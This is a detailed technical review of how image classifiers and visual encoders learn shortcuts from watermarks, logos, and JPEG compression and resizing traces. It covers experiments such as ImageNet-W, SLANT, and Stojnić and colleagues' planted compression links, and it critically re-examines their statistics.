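Whether a model learns the artefact also depends on the amount of training data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The length of that description is the number of bits needed to describe a rule, plus the bits needed to correct its errors on the training images. A complex rule takes more bits to describe but saves some bits on every image. In an invented example, a rule for recognising the object takes 9,000 more bits to describe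 than a shortcut but saves 0.3 bits per image, so it gives the shorter total description when there are more than 30,000 images.

The test used handwritten digits that networks had to sort into low and high. The ink colour was an easy but unreliable cue, and a pattern in the right-hand column of pixels served as a watermark. With more data, networks switched from colour to digit shape. In a second setup, they switched from shape to the watermark, which was more predictive but came in many versions that the network had to memorise. The dataset sizes at which the networks switched correlated closely with the predicted sizes (correlation 0.976).

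More data can therefore remove one shortcut and later introduce another. The carton watermark is probably an easy cue because models respond to Chinese lettering whatever it spells. More images of the same kind may not reduce models' reliance on it.

Training settings and architecture also affect whether a model learns an artefact. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) found that larger training steps increased reliance on planted shortcuts in four image datasets. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) cites work on untrained networks showing that architecture alone can explain simplicity bias, which many researchers attribute to SGD. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared transformers with plain layered networks on artificial codes. The transformers handled noisy features better, while the plain networks were better at learning complex features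 given enough data. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters at the same width setting and used different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

None of these theories can predict which artefact a network will use if carton photographs have a watermark, a typical compression setting and studio lighting. Ranking the three would require knowing how available each is to that network, and a conspicuous watermark on part of the picture is hard to compare with faint compression marks across all of it. Paren notes that researchers do not agree on what makes a feature simple. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that earlier experiments used partly artificial images because "feature" has no general, rigorous definition.

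*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) measured a shortcut's availability in a trained network and found that it rose with the shortcut's correlation with the label, so the measure did not separate the two properties. When there were several shortcuts, the measure could also miss one that the network learned later.

Li and colleagues found that making a model less reliant on one shortcut often made it more reliant on another. But Stojnić and colleagues found that reducing an encoder's sensitivity to JPEG settings also reduced its sensitivity to other traces, such as those left by resizing and by different camera models. Both findings can be true if compression, resizing and cameras leave similar fine marks that a network detects in the same way, while a watermark and a background are separate cues that can replace each other.

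## How strongly do image classifiers rely on watermarks?

Two models trained on the same watermarked photographs can rely on the watermark to very different degrees. Lapuschkin and colleagues found this with the horse pictures in PASCAL VOC, about a fifth of which carry a source tag. They compared two models with excellent test scores, a deep neural network and a Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector classifier is an older design that measures many small patches of a picture with hand-written formulas, summarises how they differ from typical patches, and passes the summary to a simpler classifier.

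When the researchers cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, and in their main example it no longer recognised the horse. The network's output hardly changed. The Fisher vector classifier also labelled a picture of a Ferrari "horse" after the researchers pasted the tag onto it.

The network may have relied less on the tag because it had been trained on other images before PASCAL VOC. It probably already had features that responded to horses, which left little error for the tag to correct. But the same network did rely on another artefact, recognising aeroplanes by their blue padding.

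Lapuschkin and colleagues expect the Fisher vector classifier to fail on horses in the real world, but it would probably fail on only some pictures. About four-fifths of the horse pictures have no tag, so the classifier could hardly have scored well without another way to recognise them. When the researchers grouped its predictions by the parts of the picture that contributed most, they found four strategies. Two relied on the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones. The third relied on a horse with its rider, and the fourth on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. The classifier would therefore be most likely to miss a horse standing alone in a field, in a picture without a tag.

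Editing individual images shows that a watermark can determine a classifier's prediction, but not how often it does. Measuring that requires adding the watermark to every image in a test set and counting how many predictions change.

### Adding the carton watermark to every picture

Anders and colleagues tested several marks in ImageNet by extracting each one from training images, pasting it onto every validation image from a set of 100 classes, and comparing the VGG16 network's accuracy with and without it. They had identified the Chinese writing on carton images before Li and colleagues, who present it as a new discovery.

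The Chinese writing had a clear effect, but the small Latin-letter watermark from the online marketplace Alibaba, in the corner of carton images, had only a weak effect. A watermark from the class "garbage truck" also had only a weak effect, although heatmaps of the network's predictions had highlighted it. A watermark can therefore have little influence on accuracy even if it is visible in a class's training images and heatmaps.

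Li and colleagues tested the Chinese writing on many more networks. Their test set, ImageNet-W, is ImageNet's validation set with the Chinese word for "shortcut" written three times across the middle of every image, in six thin, white, half-transparent characters. At the usual input size of 224 by 224 pixels, the font size is 36, so the line of text is nearly as wide as the image and takes up about 15% of its area. Much of the object remains visible between and behind the strokes.

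They used two main measures:

$$\text{IN-W gap}=\text{accuracy on ImageNet-W}-\text{accuracy on the original images}$$

$$\text{Carton gap}=\text{carton accuracy on ImageNet-W}-\text{carton accuracy on the original images}$$

A network that ignored the watermark would have a gap of zero on both measures. A network that uses the watermark as a sign of cartons should have a negative IN-W gap, because it mislabels other objects, and a positive carton gap, because the watermark helps it recognise real cartons.

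ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose from 48% to 88%. Boxes that it had previously labelled "printer" or "modem" became cartons, but so did a hen and an ostrich. Across 19 models, Li and colleagues report an average fall of 10.7 points overall and an average rise of 26.7 points on cartons. (The figures they print for the individual models average 10.9 and 27.3.)

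These averages depend heavily on which models are included. Seven of the 19 are versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways, and they lose an average of 19.0 points, compared with 6.2 for the other 12. The table shows some of the models, including vision transformers (ViT), which process an image as a sequence of patches.

| Model | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Rise in carton accuracy (points) | Rise in average carton probability over all images (points) |
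|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26.7 | 40 | 7.56 |
| ViT-B/32 | 8.7 | 34 | 1.20 |
| ViT-L/16 | 6.2 | 34 | 0.82 |
| ViT-H/14, first trained to fill in hidden parts of images | 3.5 | 30 | 0.43 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, OpenAI's training images | 4.4 | 12 | 0.01 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, LAION | 3.6 | 16 | 0.03 |

The CLIP models were not trained on ImageNet. They classify a picture by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the 1,000 class names and choosing the closest. Their accuracy on cartons still rose by 12 to 16 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to watermarked cartons in web data such as LAION.

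All 32 models in an extended list showed the same pattern. Each lost overall accuracy and gained 6 to 52 points of accuracy on cartons.

### How much of the lost accuracy is due to the carton shortcut?

It is tempting to read ResNet-50's fall of 26.7 points as the share of pictures that it now mistakes for cartons. The probabilities rule this out, at least for confident mistakes. Averaged over all validation images, the probability that ResNet-50 gives to "carton" rises from 0.07% to 7.63%. With an average that low, only a limited share of images can have a carton probability of 50% or more:

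$$\text{share of images with }P(\text{carton})\ge 0.5\;\le\;\frac{0.0763}{0.5}\approx 15.3\%$$

So at least 11 of the 26.7 points come from images where "carton" stays below 50%. "Carton" may still be the top guess in some of these, since a class with a probability of 30% ranks first if all the others are lower. Some of the confident carton predictions must also be on images that ResNet-50 had already misclassified, and these don't reduce its accuracy.

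For the CLIP model trained on OpenAI's images, the same calculation shows that at most about one image in 700 can have a carton probability of 50% or more. Accuracy still falls by 4.4 points, so most of that loss must come from something other than the shortcut.

One obvious cause is that the watermark text covers part of the object. Any text in the middle of a picture would do the same, so other text can serve as a rough control. Li and colleagues tested seven strings on ResNet-50.

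| Text on the image | Fall in overall accuracy (points) | Rise in carton accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | 26.6 | 40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | 12.3 | 34 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | 6.1 | 22 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | 2.7 | 18 |
| English, "shortcut" | 6.4 | 8 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | 7.8 | 4 |
| The Latin letters a to l | 5.5 | 4 |

The Latin letters raise carton accuracy by only 4 points but lower overall accuracy by 5.5, which gives an idea of how much a line of text can reduce accuracy without the carton shortcut. The Chinese numbers lower overall accuracy by a similar 6.1 points but raise carton accuracy by 22. This comparison is better evidence for the shortcut than ResNet-50's headline fall in accuracy, because the two watermarks reduce overall accuracy almost equally and differ only in their effect on cartons.

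The control is imperfect because the strings do not cover the same amount of the picture. The Chinese characters for one, two and three consist only of horizontal strokes, while those for "shortcut" are dense. Some of the difference between 6.1 and 26.6 points may therefore come from the additional strokes. The table also fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that dense characters trigger the shortcut more strongly because they look more like the watermarks on the training images of cartons.

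They also conclude that the presence of a watermark matters rather than its content. The text's meaning does not matter, since none of these strings contains the carton factories' names, but its shape does. The three East Asian scripts raise carton accuracy by 18 to 40 points, and the other strings by only 4 to 8. Those smaller rises may not reflect reliance on watermarks, because shipping boxes often have printed text, and a model could reasonably use lettering as weak evidence for a box.

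Li and colleagues chose the string for ImageNet-W partly because it had the largest effect on ResNet-50. The median fall for the seven strings is 6.4 points, so 26.7 points is close to a worst case for this network. That figure is realistic for dense Chinese watermarks like those in the carton images, but it is a poor estimate of the damage from an ordinary agency logo or date stamp.

### Why the rise on cartons is better evidence

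Covering a carton with text should make it harder to recognise, so an increase in carton accuracy is difficult to explain without the watermark shortcut. The carton gap is therefore a cleaner measure of reliance on watermarks than the fall in overall accuracy, and the two do not always change together.

This is clearest in the SWAG models, which were trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images before ImageNet. Li and colleagues tested two versions of each of four SWAG networks. ImageNet training had changed only the final layer in one version and the whole network in the other. In all four pairs, the fully retrained version lost less accuracy overall (3.1 to 5.4 points, against 4.9 to 7.7) but gained more on cartons (18 to 30 points, against 6 to 22).

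More training on ImageNet seems to have made these networks better at both recognising partly covered objects and using a watermark that is common in ImageNet's carton images. Anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that the networks had come to rely less on the watermark.

The weakness of the carton gap is its small sample, since ImageNet's validation set has only 50 images per class. Each image therefore accounts for two percentage points, and all the reported carton gaps are even numbers. ResNet-50's 40-point rise means it recognised 44 cartons instead of 24, a change far too large to be due to chance.

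The CLIP models correctly classified only six to eight more cartons. If the writing had no systematic effect and each changed prediction were equally likely to go either way, six changes out of six would favour "carton" about once in 64 trials. Similar rises in several CLIP models add less evidence than they seem to, because all the models were tested on the same 50 cartons.

On carton images, the average carton probability rose by 12 to 14 points for two of the CLIP models trained on LAION, but by only 1.75 points for the CLIP model trained on OpenAI's images. Li and colleagues found watermarked cartons in LAION. The evidence for a learned shortcut is therefore fairly good for the LAION models and weak for the OpenAI model.

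Li and colleagues repeated the test on ImageNetV2, a later recreation of the validation set. ResNet-50 again lost 26 points overall, so this fall does not depend on one set of photographs. The carton results are coarser because ImageNetV2 has only ten carton images, each worth ten points. Two of the four CLIP models correctly classified no more cartons than before, and the other two classified two and three more. The average carton probability still rose for all four, by 4 to 19 points.

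### Which other classes respond to watermarks?

Some of ResNet-50's lost accuracy may come from classes other than "carton" that also respond to Chinese writing. Bykov and colleagues used their random strings of Chinese, Latin and Hindi characters and digits to look for such classes in 20 networks. They drew the characters from the 20 most common in each script and positioned each string at random. Because the text was random, the results don't depend on a single string chosen for its strong effect.

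To measure how well a class score separates marked from unmarked images, they started from A, the probability that a randomly chosen marked image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. A is 0.5 if the text makes no difference, 1 if it always raises the score above that of any unmarked image, and 0 if it always lowers it below. Since both directions count as sensitivity, they used

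$$d=\max(A,\;1-A)$$

Nearly all the networks had classes that were highly sensitive to Chinese characters. GoogLeNet (2014) had the most, up to 285 of its 1,000 classes. The classes whose scores rose included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", none of which has much to do with writing. This contradicts the earlier belief that the Chinese watermarks affect only the "carton" class.

A class can count among the 285 even if the writing never changes the network's prediction. In an invented example, the score for "broom" is always between −4 and −3 on unmarked pictures and between −2 and −1 on marked ones, while the score for the correct class stays at 10. Then d for "broom" is 1, the highest possible value, but the network never predicts "broom". The count also includes classes that the writing makes less likely. Because Bykov and colleagues do not say in their text how high d must be for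 a class to count as sensitive, 285 is more useful for comparing networks than as an absolute number.

Bykov and colleagues suggest that these sensitive classes may explain the loss of accuracy on ImageNet-W. The classes probably explain part of it. The text can also cover the object and lower the score for the correct class, so that a small rise in the score for "broom" changes the prediction. Neither experiment separates these two effects, because both compare a picture with text to the same picture without it.

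The layer just before the final scores, which supplies the embedding that other systems use, is also sensitive to watermarks. In this layer, DenseNet-161, ResNet-18 and GoogLeNet each had individual features with d above 0.95, which makes those features practically detectors for Chinese characters.

Bykov and colleagues then kept DenseNet-161's features fixed and trained a new final layer on Caltech-256, another collection of object photographs. Some of the new class scores also depended on Chinese characters. So a model can inherit this weakness from its encoder even when its developers use a different dataset for their own task.

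Testing random strings reveals only the kinds of mark that somebody has thought to test. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space*, Boreiko, Augustin and colleagues (2022) use a method that doesn't require guessing the cue in advance. They start from a picture and search for a limited change that makes the network as confident as possible in another class. If they change a picture of a cougar to target the cheetah class, spots should appear. Anything irrelevant that appears may be a shortcut.

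The result depends on how they limit the change. For a changed picture x and an original x₀, they require

$$\Big(\sum_i |x_i-x_{0,i}|^{p}\Big)^{1/p}\le\epsilon$$

where the sum runs over all pixel values and ε is the allowed amount of change. With p = 1, the search puts extreme colours into a few single pixels, and with p = 2 it alters the background all over the picture. They chose p = 1.5, which mostly keeps the changes on the object.

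The search showed that a watermark was a cue for the class "granny smith", a green apple. Boreiko and colleagues attribute this to a bias in the training set.

The method works only on networks trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to an image. In an ordinary network, the search finds changes that raise the score without adding anything a person could recognise. This training lowers accuracy, and the network Boreiko and colleagues used classified only 57.5% of ImageNet's images correctly. A more accurate network might not rely on the same cues, but they report that the watermark finding carried over to other ImageNet classifiers.

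### Logos in web data

Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2024), in *SLANT*, extended the search to logos of any kind. They started with CC12M, a set of about 12 million captioned web images, and used CLIP to pick out about 87,000 that consist of a logo. In a manual check of 200 of these, about 2% were not logos.

They then chose a target class, such as "traffic light", and pasted each logo into the top left corner of a set of test images. For each logo, they measured how often a model predicted the target class, and kept the 50 logos with the highest rates. One of the researchers removed any that depicted the target, which took less than two minutes per class.

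Researchers chose four ImageNet classes (traffic lights, parachutes, iPods and starfish) and found misleading logos for each. The logo of an education programme for migrants, for example, led CLIP to label a parking meter "traffic light". Logos also made several CLIP-based moderation systems in the study worse at recognising hateful memes.

It is unclear whether these are shortcuts in the same sense as the source tag on the horse photographs. Qraitem and colleagues attribute them to logos that occur together with the target in the training data, but their search measures only the model's predictions, not how often logos and targets occur together. They also mention a simpler explanation, which fits the logos for "traffic light" because many of them have the colours of one. A model can confuse a red and green emblem with a traffic light without ever having seen the two together. The source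 tag, by contrast, is connected to horses only by appearing in the same photographs.

The results are also a deliberate worst case, because the search selects the most harmful logos from tens of thousands. They are useful for judging what an attacker could do, since pasting a logo requires no knowledge of how the model works. A developer who wants to know how much the logos in ordinary photographs affect accuracy would learn more from a random sample of logos.

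Qraitem and colleagues also tested LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, when they looked for logos linked to negative descriptions of people. They report, for example, that adding the Adidas logo to a photograph of a person made a model describe that person as greedy. All these experiments on watermarks and logos date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't show how strongly the multimodal models of 2025 and 2026 respond to such marks.

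## Can invisible compression traces change what a model recognises?

A photograph saved at JPEG quality 75 usually looks the same as a copy saved at quality 95, but many visual encoders give the two copies different embeddings. If most training images of one class came from a website that compresses images heavily, a network could use the compression to recognise that class, as it does with a watermark. Experiments have produced this effect by tying compression settings to classes. The natural link between compression and class in ImageNet is much weaker, and nobody has shown that it reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

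### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder first converts each pixel from red, green and blue into one brightness value, Y, and two colour values, Cb and Cr. Lewis, in *JPEG tutorial*, gives the conversion as

$$\begin{aligned}Y&=0.299R+0.587G+0.114B\\C_b&=128-0.1687R-0.3313G+0.5B\\C_r&=128+0.5R-0.4187G-0.0813B\end{aligned}$$

A neutral grey pixel has Cb = Cr = 128 however bright it is, so only Y distinguishes one grey from another. People see fine detail in brightness much better than in colour, so the encoder can store colour more coarsely, a step called chroma subsampling. In the common 4:2:0 mode, each two-by-two block of pixels shares one Cb value and one Cr value, so four pixels need six numbers instead of twelve. The 4:4:4 mode keeps every colour value.

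The encoder then divides each channel into blocks of 8 by 8 values and applies the discrete cosine transform. CCITT's *Rec. T.81* (1992), the text of the JPEG standard, defines it as

$$S_{vu}=\frac{1}{4}\,C_uC_v\sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7}s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here s<sub>yx</sub> is the value in row y and column x after subtracting 128, C<sub>0</sub> is 1/√2, and every other C is 1. Each of the 64 resulting coefficients measures how strongly the block contains one wave pattern. The pattern alternates faster from left to right as u increases and from top to bottom as v increases. For an evenly grey block 20 levels brighter than the midpoint, the first coefficient is 160 and the other 63 are zero.

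The transform itself loses almost nothing. Most of the loss comes in the next step, quantisation, when the encoder divides each coefficient S by a step size Q from a table and rounds to the nearest whole number. The decoder multiplies that number by Q to get a restored coefficient R:

$$R=Q\times\operatorname{round}\!\left(\frac{S}{Q}\right)$$

Suppose two coefficients are 37 and 12. With a step of 10, the encoder stores 4 and 1, and the decoder returns 40 and 10. With a step of 50, the encoder stores 1 and 0, and the decoder returns 50 and 0. The larger step has exaggerated the stronger pattern and erased the weaker one. It also produces more zeros, which take up little space in the file.

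The encoder compresses the rounded numbers without further loss. To rebuild the picture, the decoder restores the coefficients, reverses the transform, enlarges the colour channels and converts the image back to red, green and blue.

The "quality" setting in image software usually scales the table of steps. Lewis's example code multiplies every step by (200 − 2q)/100 when the quality q is 50 or more. A hypothetical basic step of 40 becomes 20 at quality 75, 12 at quality 85 and 4 at quality 95. The standard has no default tables, so camera makers, websites and programmers can choose their own, and two programs may use different steps for the same quality number.

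### Which traces survive decoding and resizing?

Decoding a JPEG file does not restore the lost values. In an uncompressed photograph, a coefficient is about as likely to be 37 as 40. After compression with a step of 10, it is often close to 40 and rarely close to 37. Someone who has only the decoded pixels can divide them into the same blocks, repeat the transform and see the values bunch around multiples of 10.

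According to *In-Depth DCT Coefficient Distribution Analysis* (2020), Fan and de Queiroz developed a method that determines whether a bitmap (an image file without JPEG compression) was once a JPEG and estimates the table of steps used to compress it. Converting a dataset to an uncompressed format therefore does not remove the traces.

Compression also leaves faint edges every eight pixels, because the encoder rounds each block separately and neighbouring blocks no longer quite match. *Training CNNs in Presence of JPEG Compression* (2020) describes how forensic researchers, who look for signs of forgery, use these edges to recognise JPEG images. They can also tell from the coefficients whether an image has been compressed more than once, and sometimes which software compressed it.

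A second compression may preserve signs of the first. If the first rounds values to multiples of 10 and the second to multiples of 7, the multiples of 10 become 7, 21, 28, 42 and so on. The values 14 and 35 are missing, although rounding only to multiples of 7 would have produced them. If the second compression instead rounds to multiples of 50, everything from 30 to 70 becomes 50, and no such gap remains. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) likewise reports that stronger later compression usually damages the earlier traces.

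Resizing matters more for image recognition, because most encoders need inputs of a fixed size. Shrinking a 500 by 375 pixel photograph until its shorter side is 224 pixels reduces each 8-pixel block to about 4.8 pixels. *Detecting Resized Double JPEG Compressed Images* notes that resizing before a second compression destroys the block edges left by the first, so most methods of detecting double compression fail.

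But other traces can survive. In *Reverse engineering of double JPEG compression in the presence of image resizing*, Bianchi and Piva (2012) estimated the resize factor and original JPEG quality of images that had been resized and recompressed. Their method relies on the bunching of coefficients, which usually survives simple processing.

Resizing also leaves a trace, because the software calculates new pixels from old ones in a repeating pattern. Nataraj, Sarkar and Manjunath (2009) found in *Adding Gaussian Noise to “Denoise” JPEG for Detecting Image Resizing* that adding a suitable amount of random noise hides JPEG's eight-pixel pattern but leaves the resizing pattern detectable.

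These specialised methods each look for one kind of trace. They show that the information is often still in the pixels, but not that a network trained to recognise objects will detect it.

### Can a general-purpose encoder detect the settings?

Ramos and colleagues tested this on 47 existing encoders by reprocessing photographs in four ways. The photographs came from ImageNet and from iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal pictures.

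| Processing | Settings | Accuracy from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | Quality 75, 85 or 95, each with 4:2:0 or 4:4:4 colour | 16.7% |
| Sharpening | None, or fine detail amplified two or four times | 33.3% |
| Resizing | Original size, half or double the width and height | 33.3% |
| Interpolation | Four formulas for calculating the new pixels when resizing | 25% |

For each type of processing, they processed every training image with a randomly chosen setting and computed its embedding without changing the encoder. They then trained a linear classifier, which can only take weighted sums of the numbers in the embedding, to predict the setting. In later work, Stojnić and colleagues use the term "metadata prediction" (MP) for the accuracy of such a classifier on new images.

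Because the settings were random, a picture's subject doesn't help predict its setting, so any accuracy above chance must come from traces of the processing.

Of the 47 encoders, 24 were trained to match images with text, as CLIP is. Some of these identified the JPEG, sharpening and resizing settings of ImageNet pictures with more than 80% accuracy. Results varied among encoders trained on class labels, and the ConvNeXt models did best. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions, generally did worst. Interpolation was the hardest type of processing to identify, but the best encoders still scored well above 25%.

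Ramos and colleagues compressed the images before each encoder's usual resizing and cropping, so useful traces must have survived those steps. The JPEG result is more impressive because the classifier had to identify the latest setting even though the ImageNet files had varied, unknown compression histories.

The JPEG settings are the best test of traces that people cannot see, since even quality 75 looks good to most viewers. Some other settings have more visible effects. People would probably notice many of the pictures with fine detail amplified four times, and halving the width and height removes three-quarters of the pixels.

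Accurate metadata prediction also does not show that the encoder confuses objects, which requires a different experiment to test. An embedding has hundreds of numbers, and some combination of them could record compression while barely affecting which objects the encoder treats as similar.

### When compression agrees or conflicts with the class

Ramos and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a test image by a vote among the training images with the most similar embeddings. They used the ten nearest images for ImageNet and the single nearest image for iNaturalist. They compared five ways of processing the images. A and B stand for two processing settings, such as two JPEG qualities.

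| Set-up | Test image | Training images of its class | Training images of other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-same | A | A | A |
| All-diff | A | B | B |
| Pos-same | A | A | B |
| Neg-same | A | B | A |
| Uniform | A | Random | Random |

In pos-same, a shared compression setting points to the correct class. In neg-same, it points to all the wrong ones. Stojnić and colleagues use the difference in accuracy between these two set-ups as a measure of how far processing interferes with recognition. They call it semantic prediction distraction (SPD):

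$$\text{SPD}=\left|\,\text{accuracy}_{\text{pos-same}}-\text{accuracy}_{\text{neg-same}}\right|$$

In a hypothetical case where accuracy is 80% in pos-same and 74% in neg-same, the SPD is 6 points. This combines the gain from a favourable setting with the loss from an unfavourable one. If accuracy with uniform compression were 78%, a user would lose 4 points in the unfavourable setting, rather than 6.

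The gap between pos-same and neg-same was large for some encoders. JPEG compression had the greatest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. Interpolation mostly made little difference. Encoders trained on captions were again the most sensitive, followed by some trained on class labels, while self-supervised encoders were the least affected.

By contrast, all-diff and uniform usually gave results only slightly below all-same. A simple model of similarity shows why. Suppose the goldfish most similar to a test goldfish scores 0.80, the most similar carp scores 0.78, and sharing a JPEG setting with the test image adds 0.05. In neg-same, only the carp shares the setting, so its score rises to 0.83 and it ranks above the goldfish. In all-diff, neither shares it, so the goldfish ranks first.

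In the uniform case, both classes contain images that share the test image's JPEG setting and so get the similarity bonus. With 1,300 goldfish and six settings, about 217 goldfish share the test image's setting, and one of them is likely to be nearly as similar to it as the best match in the whole class. So an encoder can be very sensitive to compression and still classify well, as long as compression is unrelated to class in the images it searches.

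Ramos and colleagues describe pos-same and neg-same as extreme. The experiment needed a different training set for each test image, because no single set could make every class conflict with its own compression at once. They argue that such cases could still arise for particular images. This is most plausible when there are only two labels and each comes from its own source. If an archive supplied all the healthy scans at quality 75 and a hospital supplied all the diseased ones at quality 95, a new diseased scan at quality 75 would match the neg-same setup exactly. A collection of 1,000 classes from many websites is much less likely to produce such a clear conflict.

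The effect is also small in at least one standard network. For a ResNet-50 trained on unaltered ImageNet photographs, Stojnić and colleagues report an SPD of 2.7 points for JPEG and 4.2 points for resizing. The network's ordinary nearest-neighbour accuracy was 78.2%. Such a network still recognises most objects even when compression conflicts with the class as completely as possible.

It is only partly clear why encoders trained on captions are more sensitive. Ramos and colleagues suspect that their training images are given too few random changes to colour and sharpness, and a small training experiment supported this. But SigLIP, another family trained on captions without strong changes of this kind, records less information about JPEG. Ramos and colleagues say they cannot identify the cause, partly because companies often keep the training images private.

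### Does ImageNet link compression to class?

Stojnić and colleagues propose that encoders learn to detect compression because it helps predict the labels or captions in their training data. Their first evidence is the weak link between JPEG settings and class mentioned earlier. They treated each combination of quality and chroma subsampling as one setting and found a Cramér's V of 0.047 in the standard ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in the larger ImageNet-21k.

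The part of each value that is due to chance can be estimated. If class and setting were unrelated, χ² would average about (r − 1)(c − 1), where r is the number of classes and c the smaller number of settings. Putting this into the formula for V gives

$$V_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{r-1}{n}}$$

This comes to roughly 0.03 for ImageNet-1k, which has about 1.3 million images, and 0.04 for ImageNet-21k, which has about 14 million. Stojnić and colleagues do not give these figures, and they do not report a correction for chance or a V for shuffled labels.

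Subtracting the square of the chance level from the square of V leaves about 0.038 for ImageNet-1k and 0.055 for ImageNet-21k. By this rough estimate, the link between compression and class is weak but real in both datasets, and it remains stronger in ImageNet-21k.

Stojnić and colleagues then compared networks of four designs trained on each dataset. Those trained on ImageNet-21k were consistently better at identifying processing and showed more distraction. Their explanation predicts this, but the datasets differ in much more than V. ImageNet-21k has about ten times as many images and many more classes, some of which differ only in fine detail. A network that has to tell similar species apart may keep more fine detail of every kind, including compression marks. Stojnić and colleagues also mention minor differences in the networks' training.

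Ramos and colleagues found that, among networks trained on class labels, ConvNeXts were generally more sensitive to processing than ViTs. All of these networks had learned from ImageNet-21k, so the training data cannot explain the difference. It may come from the design or from the input size, since the ConvNeXts took 384-pixel images and the ViTs took 224-pixel ones. At 384 pixels, a photograph of 500 by 375 keeps almost its original scale, so more of its compression marks survive.

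### Planting the link on purpose

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels between 75 and 95 with two chroma subsampling modes, and randomly assigned one setting to each ImageNet-1k class. They then recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and otherwise one of the 22 chosen at random. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of seven versions of the dataset, with p ranging from 0 to 100%.

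The photographs and labels were the same in every version, so only the link between compression and class changed. V is roughly equal to p in this design. The strength of the clue for an individual image follows from the set-up. Compared with a class that has a different assigned setting, an image's own class is more likely to produce its assigned setting by a factor of

$$\text{likelihood ratio}=1+\frac{22p}{1-p}$$

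| p | Images with their class's setting | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.5% | 1 |
| 10% | 14.1% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 23.6% | 6.5 |
| 50% | 52.3% | 23 |
| 80% | 80.9% | 89 |
| 100% | 100% | Unlimited |

Even at 100%, compression alone never identifies the class, because about 45 classes share each setting. A network can use the setting to narrow 1,000 classes to about 45, but it still needs the picture's content to choose among them.

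As p rose, the networks became better at identifying JPEG settings, and those settings interfered more with their predictions. Accuracy on the original test photographs did not fall noticeably when the planted link was weak, but it fell increasingly as the link strengthened. When Stojnić and colleagues processed the test images with the same links as the training images, accuracy rose with p.

The opposite results on the two test sets are good evidence that the model learned a shortcut. If recompression had simply damaged the training images, accuracy should not have improved on test images with the same damage.

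The main result held for more than one model design and more than one kind of trace. Two vision transformers also became more sensitive as the link between JPEG settings and classes grew stronger. A ResNet-50 did too when Stojnić and colleagues tied the classes to 13 levels of resizing instead of JPEG settings.

They also tied compression completely to some classes and left it random in the rest. This affected sensitivity more than tying it to only some of the images in every class, probably because the network never has to classify an image of a completely tied class without the clue.

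### Why sensitivity spreads to other traces

When Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on images whose JPEG compression was deliberately linked to their class, the networks also became better at identifying resizing, camera make and aperture, although the team had not linked any of these to the classes. The team concludes that the networks learn to use fine pixel-level traces in general, not just those left by JPEG compression.

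Measurements inside the network support this. ResNet-50 processes an image in five stages. In a network trained on the original ImageNet, a classifier could identify JPEG settings well from the output of the second stage and slightly better from the third, but less well from the later ones. When the training data contained a strong planted link, the classifier's accuracy kept improving through the later stages. Resizing followed the same pattern.

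So the ordinary network also detects compression early on, but discards much of that information before it classifies the object. Early stages respond to small patterns such as edges and textures, which compression changes. When compression is linked to class, training can lead the later stages to keep this information because it helps predict the class. The features that carry it probably respond to resizing as well.

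A link between JPEG quality and class could make a model sensitive to resizing, even if image size and class are unrelated in the training data. Anyone who checks a dataset one setting at a time might miss this.

### How far the experiment applies to real datasets

The controlled training is much stronger evidence than the comparison of the two ImageNets, but it shows only that a link between compression and class can create a shortcut. The links already in ImageNet may be too weak to do so.

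Even a planted p of 10% gives a V of about 0.1, roughly twice the value in ImageNet-1k. The comparison is rough because V depends on the number of settings, and ImageNet's files may not have exactly 22. But if planted links this weak or somewhat stronger cause no noticeable loss on ordinary test images, ImageNet's natural link probably causes little or none. At 10%, matching compression multiplies the odds of a class by only 3.4, and a clear view of the object is usually much stronger evidence.

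Stojnić and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the natural link between compression and class has an effect. With p at zero, metadata prediction for JPEG was close to chance, but it was higher for the network trained on the original ImageNet. They take this to confirm that the link exists in the original dataset.

The difference may also arise because the network with p at zero was trained on images randomly recompressed with 22 settings, including all six used in the prediction test. It therefore had more training in recognising objects regardless of those settings than the network trained on the original files. A fairer comparison would be to train on the original files after shuffling their compression within the dataset, but this is hard to do because recompression does not reliably erase the earlier marks.

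Labels cannot be the whole explanation either, because self-supervised encoders train without labels and still retain some information about processing. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that these encoders use compression to match different views of the same image, since those views share a processing history. That would also be a shortcut, but it could arise even if compression were balanced across classes.

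### Do generated images carry the same traces?

Stojnić and colleagues expected images from Stable Diffusion, a program that generates pictures from text, to be free of such traces because the images involve no camera and can all be saved in the same way. They trained a network on generated images of the ImageNet classes, all compressed with one high-quality JPEG setting, but found it about as sensitive to the traces as a network trained on the original photographs.

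| Training images | JPEG prediction | Resizing prediction | JPEG distraction (points) | Resizing distraction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 37.3% | 63.4% | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Stable Diffusion images | 29.9% | 61.6% | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 33.3% | – | – |

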